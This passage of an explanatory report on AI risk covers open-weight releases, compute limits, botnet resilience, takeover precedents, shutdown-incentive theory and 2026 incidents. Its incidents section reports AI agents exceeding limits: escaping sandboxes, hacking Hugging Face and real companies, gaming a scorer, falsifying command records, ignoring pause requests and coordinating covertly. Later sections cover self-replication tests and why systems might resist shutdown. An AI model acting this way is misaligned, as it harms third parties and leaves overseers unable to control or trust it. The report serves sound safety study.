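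From then on, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a customer or strengthen the safeguards on copies that other people hold. AISI points out that users value some of this independence, because they can keep their data private and build on a model that its developer can't change or withdraw. Safeguards trained into the model itself offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times.

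*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. AISI still found the modified model level with a leading closed model from June.

Hacking and programming require many of the same skills, such as understanding unfamiliar code, working out why it fails and persisting. A developer therefore can't remove all the skills a model would use for hacking without making it worse at programming, its main job. Someone who has the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in. Removing them still helps, because retraining takes more effort than asking again. Removal might work better for a subject such as pathogens, where the danger depends more on specialised facts.

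A release can be permanent without being a disaster. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". At the end of October, after a wave of serious software flaws came to light, he largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted to being nervous. He stresses that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

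One of Lambert's examples is less reassuring than he suggests. *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get someone to visit a prepared website, but criminals routinely do this. Lambert's argument answers predictions of social collapse well, but it is weaker against the worry that many more people can now afford a serious attack.

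### From a hundred thousand chips to a few

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a single cluster of only a few chips can then run it. If each copy needed ten chips, a company that trained a model on 100,000 chips could use them to run 10,000 copies, while a thief with ten chips could run one. One copy would be enough to write an exploit, but not to match the company's output.

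A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro won't fit in an ordinary home computer's memory. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of earlier frontier models within a year. Controls on large data centres can do little about an ability once a model that has it can run on a home computer.

Running costs are also falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence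 is Falling Rapidly*).

Tabarrok takes this as a reason to worry less about open models, since closed ones keep getting smarter and cheaper. That makes sense for ordinary customers, but a criminal may be willing to pay more for a model that nobody monitors. Such a model may also be cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long attack run cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models and about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model.

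Roodman measured the fall in the price of *answers*, which is easy to confuse with algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to *train* a model of a given ability. Barnett cites a yearly fall of 3 to 60 times in that compute. The price of answers also falls when chips get cheaper, and developers can lower it by spending more on training, if this gives them a smaller model that is just as good. A 13-fold fall in price therefore doesn't mean that a hidden laboratory could train a dangerous model with a thirteenth of the chips.

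### How long a limit on chips would last

Suppose a government inspects large clusters of chips but leaves small ones alone, and that training a dangerous model takes *F* times more chips than an uninspected cluster contains. If better methods divide the compute needed by *g* each year, the remaining gap after *t* years is *F* divided by *g* to the power *t*. The small cluster becomes large enough when

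*t* = ln(*F*) / ln(*g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *F* is 1,000, progress of 3 times a year closes the gap in 6.9 / 1.1, or about 6.3 years. Progress of 60 times a year closes it in about 1.7.

| Situation | *F* | Time at 3 times a year | Time at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needs 1,000 times the uninspected limit | 1,000 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| The government makes the limit ten times stricter | 10,000 | 8.4 years | 2.2 years |
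| 100 uninspected clusters train one model together | 10 | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |

A treaty's compute threshold would last about two years longer at the slow rate if it were ten times stricter, but less than seven months longer at the fast rate. Inspectors would also have to check many more places. A government that doesn't know which rate is right can't tell whether its threshold will last two years or six.

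The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, that the small cluster never gets more or better chips, and that its owners know the latest methods. It also assumes that they train for no longer than a large company would, and that their cluster has enough memory. Some of these assumptions make the estimated times too long. If the owners could upgrade each year to chips 1.5 times as fast, for example, the estimate would fall from 6.3 years to 4.6.

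Other errors would make the estimated times too short. Researchers test many new methods on large clusters, so a ban that closed those clusters would probably slow algorithmic progress. When the small cluster caught up with today's dangerous model, large companies would be far ahead if they were still free to train, perhaps with better defences. If everyone else had stopped, the hidden group could be alone at the frontier.

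The calculation applies only to a model that somebody still has to train. Once a model is public, anyone with enough chips to run it can use it, and many people already have enough.

### Chips in known places

AI chips are much harder to copy than AI models. The few factories that make the best chips depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Barnett thinks a simpler way to make such chips is unlikely to emerge soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Governments could therefore track new chips more easily than those already sold.

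The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Most are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing fast, and a hidden training run depends on how many chips somebody has, not on their share of the world's total. Trade data suggest that smugglers have moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips, within the range Barnett gives for training a frontier model. They are probably scattered among many buyers, who would have to bring them together or link them up.

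To make smuggling harder, governments could require new chips to confirm their location securely and to stop working if they can't. Barnett wants this check to be always on and resistant to tampering, because a check that the owner can switch off wouldn't reliably establish where the chip is. It would not help with chips that lack it, and it would not detect whether a chip in an approved location was training a forbidden model. Barnett also suggests that small customers should rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips. This would keep the hardware in a few large data centres, though the firms that run them would need to know what their customers were doing.

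### Theft, imitation and scattered training

A thief who copies a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait three months, or seven, for an open model to catch up, and might get a model its developer had judged too dangerous to release. Theft can also go unnoticed, unlike an open release, which is public. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further if only a small group had them, though confirming that the spread had stopped would be as hard as confirming that the weights had been deleted.

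Distillation is another kind of copying, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. Good security can't entirely prevent it, because a closed model's customers have to see its answers. American companies accuse Chinese developers of relying on distillation, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against it. The commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the charge, since it improved despite those defences. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, credits the gains of its previous model to its own design.

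Neither Moonshot nor an enthusiastic commentator is a neutral source, and the defences may have failed. But under either explanation, keeping a model closed looks like a weak way to contain an ability. Either Moonshot copied the model even though access to the weights was restricted, or other developers can reach nearly the same level by themselves within months.

Training could also spread without being noticed. Developers normally train a large model in one place because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. In distributed training, each site works on its own for a while and then sends the others a summary of its changes, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough. If this worked perfectly, a hundred small clusters could do the work of one a hundred times larger, as in the last row of the table. In practice, some effort would be wasted, and the sites' operators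 would have to keep their cooperation secret.

Barnett points out that frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on making distributed training more efficient. He suggests limiting how much memory an uninspected cluster may have, so that it can't hold a large model. Internet providers could look for the regular bursts of data that the training sites exchange, although a skilled group might disguise them. If neither worked, he would use intelligence agencies or lower the permitted size of a cluster again.

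## What makes a capable actor hard to stop

How hard it is to stop an actor, whether a person or an AI system, depends on its situation as well as its abilities. For example, a thief who steals a model's weights can run the model, but the police may still find the thief's machines and unplug them. Six conditions make an actor harder to stop: it has no single point of failure, it has its own resources, it can hide, it acts faster than its opponents can decide, other people would suffer if it stopped, and its opponents are divided. Criminals and conquerors have benefited from these conditions without being much cleverer than the people they fought.

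### Two botnets

Botnets, the hijacked computer networks that Amodei worries about, show how software can survive an attack on part of it. Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008, had no single server that defenders could seize. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how each infected machine used a formula to generate 250 internet addresses a day and contacted them for new instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those addresses to send instructions, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the bodies that manage internet addresses formed a group to block them. The author then released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with more than 100 countries.

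The group made a few mistakes, and the author updated nearly a million machines, but defenders mostly kept the author from using the botnet. They were much less successful at cleaning the infected computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million still infected after six years, although the attackers had abandoned them long before. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their machines, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere.

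Police had more control over Emotet, a botnet whose owners rented it to other criminals. It ran on several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over those servers and redirected the infected machines to servers of their own, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). In April, they used this control to uninstall Emotet from those machines.

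Emotet was back by November 2021. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on machines TrickBot already controlled. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), of the security company Check Point, soon measured Emotet's activity at no less than half its earlier level. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown in October 2020, when a group of companies shut down 94% of its core servers.

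An AI system with copies in several companies' data centres would also survive the loss of any one data centre. The best countermeasure is to keep the weights from leaving the developer's machines. If that failed, responders would have to remove all the copies at about the same time and then keep looking for any they had missed. An AI without human partners might be easier to suppress than the Emotet botnet, which people rebuilt after police disrupted it, because the AI could recover in the same way only if it could do the work of both the gang and the program.

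### Money, hiding and speed

Emotet's owners could afford to replace what they lost. Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) quotes Britain's National Crime Agency, which found that they spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure in two years, while $10.5 million moved through their accounts on one virtual-currency platform. An AI would probably need more money than they did, because a large model needs specialised chips, whereas the Conficker worm could run on almost any unprotected Windows computer. It might earn the money, steal it, or persuade someone to pay. Developers can refuse to give an agent a payment account, and cloud companies can check who is renting their chips.

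Hiding helped both botnets. Conficker disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, and it blocked access to security websites. Emotet's code kept changing, so antivirus programs that looked for known code could miss it. But infected machines had to communicate, which gave defenders a way to find them. Once the working group had registered the addresses that Conficker's machines were contacting, it could count those machines.

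Copies of an AI that worked together would have to communicate, and they would use a lot of chips and electricity. They would be hardest to notice where heavy computing is normal, such as in a large data centre or inside the company that built them. Developers can keep activity logs that the AI cannot alter, but someone has to understand them. OpenAI, for example, was slow to recognise what its agents had done.

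Defenders are often slow even when they know what to do. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Conficker exploited about four weeks before the worm appeared, yet a third of Windows machines still lacked it in January 2009. The operation against Emotet followed a two-year investigation, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). An AI agent might copy itself or move money in minutes. Automatic circuit breakers can act just as fast, but only on dangers that someone anticipated. Operators can also slow an agent, for instance by capping how many machines it may start in an hour.

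### Copying against removal

In a simple model, each copy of a program makes new copies at an average rate *b*, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate *d*. If *b* is no greater than *d*, the copies eventually die out. If *b* is greater, they may still die out by chance while there are only a few of them.

Let *q* be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. Either defenders remove the copy before it reproduces, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or it reproduces first, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). If it reproduces, there are two copies, and both of their lines have to disappear, which has probability *q*². Therefore

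*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*).

When *b* is greater than *d*, the solution that applies is *q* = *d*/*b*, so a single copy's line survives with probability 1 − *d*/*b*. If there are *n* copies at the start, all their lines disappear with probability (*d*/*b*)ⁿ, so at least one survives with probability 1 − (*d*/*b*)ⁿ.

| Removal rate divided by copying rate | Chance of survival from 1 copy | From 10 copies | From 100 copies |
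|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

While only one copy of a program exists, even a mediocre effort to remove it will probably succeed. Once there are a hundred copies, an effort that removes them at 95% of the rate at which they appear will almost certainly fail, although a slightly faster one would eventually succeed. Defenders can also slow the copying, for example by repairing the flaws that let the program spread or by refusing to rent chips to unknown customers.

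Containment may take a very long time, even if it eventually succeeds. Asghari and colleagues found that in the median country, the number of machines infected with the Conficker worm fell by 37% a year after peaking. At that rate, it would take about 30 years for a million infected machines to fall to one.

The model assumes that the rates stay constant and that each copy survives or fails independently of the others. Real copies often share a weakness, so one repair might stop them all. But an AI that noticed copies disappearing might change its methods, as Conficker's author did. Its copying rate would also depend heavily on how quickly it could get chips, because each new copy of a large model would need many.

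### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

A small group can defeat a much larger one if its opponents are divided. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that an AI would not need overwhelming power to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, but had to flee when its people rebelled. In 1521 he came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule, and took the city. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, as a civil war was ending, and captured the emperor Atahualpa. Atahualpa had some 40,000 men nearby, according to *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, from the textbook publisher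 Macmillan. Kokotajlo suggests his men held back partly because they feared for his life. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had only about 1,000 European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the invaders' success. He guesses that they were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they or their countrymen had done this before and their opponents had not. They knew how to win allies and which promises they could get away with breaking. An AI with a similar advantage might start by advising one group in a conflict and end up ruling all of them.

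Readers of the essay objected that European diseases were a major reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the capital, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that disease did not help Afonso. But Afonso took ports, not whole empires, and an epidemic had helped cause the Inca civil war that Pizarro exploited. The Spaniards' horses and steel may also have given them a bigger advantage than Kokotajlo allows. Another reader asked why small groups don't take over countries this way today, and suggested that other powers might punish them.

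Three successes show how much a small force can gain from other people's quarrels, though not how often such a force wins. Most of the soldiers who took Tenochtitlan were not Spanish, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies. The closest parallel would be a company or government that accepted help from an uncontrolled AI because it feared a rival more. Rivals could agree in advance to refuse such offers and to warn one another about them. The response to Conficker is a modest precedent, since competing security companies worked together with no official body in charge.

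### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology or other resources large enough to let one actor dominate the world. A government, a company or an AI could have one. An actor can be very hard to stop without anything close to that lead. Emotet's owners, who were never close to running a country, recovered from an international police operation.

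How large a lead an actor would need depends on whether its opponents act together. Suppose one actor has a fifth of the world's power and eight others have a tenth each. The eight could defeat it if they joined forces, but it could defeat them one at a time, especially if it gained the resources of each one it beat. An actor might therefore come to dominate the world without starting out stronger than everyone else combined. However, a losing state with nuclear weapons could still do terrible damage to the winner.

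If an AI had already gained such an advantage, the other conditions would hardly matter, because no one could use the countermeasures. People would have to act while the lead was still small. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to gain roughly this kind of lead over its rivals, but that lead would help people keep control of AI only if the United States could control the systems behind it.

### Dependence and gradual disempowerment

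An actor is also harder to stop when stopping it would hurt people its opponents care about. After Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, the emperor's army could not attack without risking his life. Police face the same problem with hostage-takers. An AI could gain similar protection without threatening anyone if a hospital came to rely on it. The hospital could make a shutdown safer by keeping a backup system and having staff practise working without the AI.

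*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence could spread through a whole society until people had permanently lost control, even if no AI rebelled. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This lets people put pressure on institutions by striking, refusing orders or not buying. If AI took over most of these roles, institutions would have much less reason to respond to that pressure.

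Competition would make it hard for companies to keep people in charge, because those that did might lose business to those that didn't. Losing influence in one area could also weaken people in others. For example, companies that employed almost nobody could use their profits to lobby against limits on AI, and governments that taxed those companies instead of wages would have less reason to refuse. Someone could still switch off a particular system at every stage, but fewer people would have both the power and a reason to do it.

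*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a long time, or governments paused it, people might have time to reorganise. Another reply is that people could delegate a great deal of work without giving up control, by keeping the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*).

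A company that pays staff to stay able to work without AI bears the cost every year and may never need those skills. Regulators could require all its competitors to do the same, as they require hospitals to have emergency generators. This would be much easier before the skills disappear. Kulveit and colleagues also call for international coordination and for research into how much influence people are losing, which nobody yet measures well.

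### Why a system might resist

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that many AI systems would have a reason to resist being switched off, whatever their goals. A robot built only to win at chess cannot win if someone turns it off, so a sufficiently capable one would have a reason to keep itself running unless its designers took care to prevent this. It would also have reasons to obtain more computing power and to stop anyone from changing its goal. These aims are instrumental, meaning they help it reach some other goal.

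*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, states part of this idea mathematically. Suppose a system can end in any of ten final states. If it allows itself to be switched off, it ends in one particular state, but if it stays on, it can choose among the other nine. If each state's value is drawn at random from the same distribution, the switched-off state will be the best only one time in ten, so a system that always chooses the best outcome will avoid shutdown in 90% of cases. The paper proves more general results of this kind for environments with certain symmetries.

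Their theorem counts possible goals, but developers do not pick goals at random. Training might make goals that favour accepting shutdown much more common, or less common, than they would be if every goal were equally likely. The theorem also describes a system that always finds the best course of action, which no real model does. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions, but experiments are still needed to learn how training shapes a model's goals. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the argument is conditional and does not show that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who try to intervene. Some AI agents have already resisted or evaded limits in tests, which is more direct evidence than either paper offers.

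### The off-switch game

Designers might be able to give a system a reason to accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analyse a robot that wants whatever a particular person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

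Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action would be worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it would be worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks, and the person always judges correctly, the person allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. The expected value is then

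0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the person knows something it doesn't. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value. If it is sure the action is worth +10, it expects +10 whether it acts immediately or asks first, so even a small chance that the person will wrongly switch it off makes acting without asking better.

People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth 6 − 14*e* in this example. If *e* is above about 43%, the robot does better to switch itself off without asking. A more confident robot stops asking at a much lower error rate and acts without permission instead.

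| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who is always right | Error rate above which asking is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot may be wrongly confident about what people want. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey gave examples in which a system loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because its programmers made errors in describing what people might want. Those are the situations in which people would most need the off switch. Making the robot more uncertain would not fully solve the problem, because a robot that learns about people from experience will normally become more certain over time.

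The game also assumes that developers can make a robot care about what a person wants. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone can reliably do this with current methods. For a system whose only goal is to win at chess, the person's judgement is useful only if it helps the system win. Developers could instead try to train a system to accept shutdown even when it is confident that the person is wrong, but they would have to check that the training had worked.

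### What the undecidability proof covers

Some people argue that mathematics has already settled whether anyone could contain a superintelligence. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no general method can contain one perfectly. They define containment as a procedure that stops a program from acting if its actions would harm people, and otherwise lets it act. This requires a test that can take any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running the program would cause harm.

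No test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will cause harm. Suppose such a test existed. Take any program *T*, and write a second program that runs *T* in isolation and does something harmful if *T* ever finishes. The second program causes harm exactly when *T* finishes, so testing it for harm would show whether *T* finishes or runs forever. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

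Alfonseca and colleagues' proof applies to anything that can run arbitrary programs, however unintelligent it is. They acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of absolute safety, and that this usually goes well enough, but they think it is unclear whether the same would hold for a superintelligence.

A problem that no single method can solve in general may still be solvable in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with about 40 tiny programs that people believed, but had not proved, would run forever. These were candidates in the "busy beaver" contest, which is to find how much a program of a given size can do before it stops. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur mathematicians announced a computer-checked proof that settled the contest for programs of that size. Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial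 Intelligence* that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but he accepts that people can completely verify a simple program for playing noughts and crosses.

A guard can also avoid the problem by being too strict. It could allow only actions that someone had proved safe and block everything else. This would prevent harmful actions but also some harmless ones, so it would not count as containment under the proof's definition. It would be hard to find enough useful actions that anyone could prove safe. The proof also doesn't rule out interrupting a program after it starts. Someone can cut the power to a computer without predicting what it would have done next, provided they do so in time.

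The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee for every possible system. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in the best case the error rate could be made as small as anyone liked, but never zero. Yampolskiy considers any remaining risk too much when humanity's survival is at stake. But the theorem doesn't measure the risk for a particular system and set of safeguards, which people would have to estimate by testing them. Experience with ordinary software is a poor guide, because most of it isn't trying to get past the test. A capable AI that wanted to escape could look for the cases its safeguards get wrong.

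## What AI agents have done outside their limits

Most of the evidence of AI agents going beyond their limits comes from cybersecurity tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2026. Both companies had turned off some safeguards to measure how well their models could hack. In both cases, the agents got into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests.

### Three warnings at OpenAI

The trouble at OpenAI began on 8 May, when the company accidentally gave an agent an impossible task during a training run. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files but had no internet access. It tried to get out through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent used the same service to leave a note asking for a file it needed, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had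 given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without hacking anything, according to the company's August technical report. By 26 May some agents had also found a way onto the internet.

OpenAI had three chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. But the leaders who later handled the incident didn't know how important this was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service.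 Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' logins and blocked the routes they knew about.

The June decision suggests that missing information was only part of the problem. The staff on call knew about the message board, but either didn't see why it mattered or had no clear rule about when to stop a run.

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and on 8 July agents got back onto the internet and built a new message board. Staff had rebuilt the service and cleared the old messages, but they were still running a model that had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during that training, so the model had already learned the behaviour before staff rebuilt the service.

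Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face using login details already exposed on the internet and previously unknown software flaws. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster.

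Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day. It began stopping the evaluation runs and locked away the weights of the research model behind most of the activity. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

### Cheating on an impossible test

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the second message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

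Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, but some of the software had no usable weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within four hours, the agents worked out how to generate the codes without breaking in, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

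The agents cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ended their own runs to trigger the scorer so that the rest could learn from the result. One agent paused because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". The agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

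The agents sometimes tried to hide what they had done. In more than 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had falsified part of the record to show a different command from the one it had run. The investigators saw only small, easily noticed trials of this technique, and did not see any agent succeed in changing the original records. They also found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

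METR's findings have limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators weren't asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. OpenAI has little reason to invent such embarrassing details, but it might have left others out.

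METR found that the agents' attack on Hugging Face died down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alert. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. OpenAI stopped the later activity on its own network, but the main attack seems to have been nearly over before anyone at the company knew about it.

### Anthropic's search of its records

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked whether its Claude models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's search of 141,006 evaluation runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests.

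Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. The package stayed up for about an hour before the library's automatic security systems removed it, and 15 real computers ran it. Claude then used login details stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Anthropic judged that an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had the most serious impact. That model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised the same thing, but it usually continued when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, so it may have stopped only by chance.

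The first search had missed some of the runs with internet access. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. It also reported that a much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, had found nothing else as serious. The two affected organisations that the company managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Without Anthropic's searches, these incidents might never have been discovered, and other developers may have similar records that they haven't searched.

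Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whichever way let them continue. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a later re-creation of one of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

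These incidents were smaller than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single copy of Claude working towards the goal it had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate or hide evidence.

### What the agents lacked

OpenAI's agents met only some of the conditions that make an actor hard to stop.

| Condition | Present? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No single point of failure | Mostly no | The agents rebuilt their message board, but the models ran on OpenAI's machines |
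| Own resources | No | They relied on OpenAI's chips and other people's logins |
| Ability to hide | Partly | Staff missed or misread the signs for weeks, though the agents concealed little |
| Greater speed than opponents | Yes | They entered Hugging Face's systems three days after getting back online, and OpenAI noticed eight days later |
| Harm to others from stopping | No | Research was delayed, but no customer relied on the main model |
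| Divided opponents | Partly | Hugging Face and OpenAI each saw only part of the attack |

The agents reached other companies' computers, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that they never copied their own weights out of OpenAI's. This mattered most, because it meant OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs, without searching anyone else's machines for copies. The agents also had no money. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and all of them failed.

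### Whether a model can copy itself

Researchers have also tested whether models could copy themselves onto other machines. They usually break the job into steps and test those. RepliBench, a set of 20 such tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers getting a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. For example, a model may have to pass the identity checks for a financial account or rent machines from a cloud company.

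UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and still struggled to install a copy of themselves and keep access to the machine it ran on. The tests simplified the real tasks, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. The institute had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted.

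Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight models on five tasks each in a controlled environment. They completed 26 of the 40 attempts, or 65%.

By May 2026 models had got better at installing a working copy of a model on another computer. In Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, researchers asked models to break into a vulnerable computer, copy a set of weights onto it and start the copy running. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, though both were copying the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than their own. Qwen models also copied themselves, with success rates between 6% and 33%, and a successful copy could then attack another machine.

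Even at the lower success rates, a program that can keep trying could copy itself. If a model succeeds one time in three and attacks five similar machines, it has about an 87% chance of making at least one copy, assuming each attempt is independent. But the machines would have to be badly protected and have suitable chips. One of the smaller Qwen models ran on a single data-centre chip, though most computers don't have one.

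Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks a rogue AI will soon be impossible to switch off because it could steal its own weights and copy itself to thousands of machines, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Other experts quoted there consider the tests too easy, and one compared the target machines to "soft jelly". Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about an AI acting alone.

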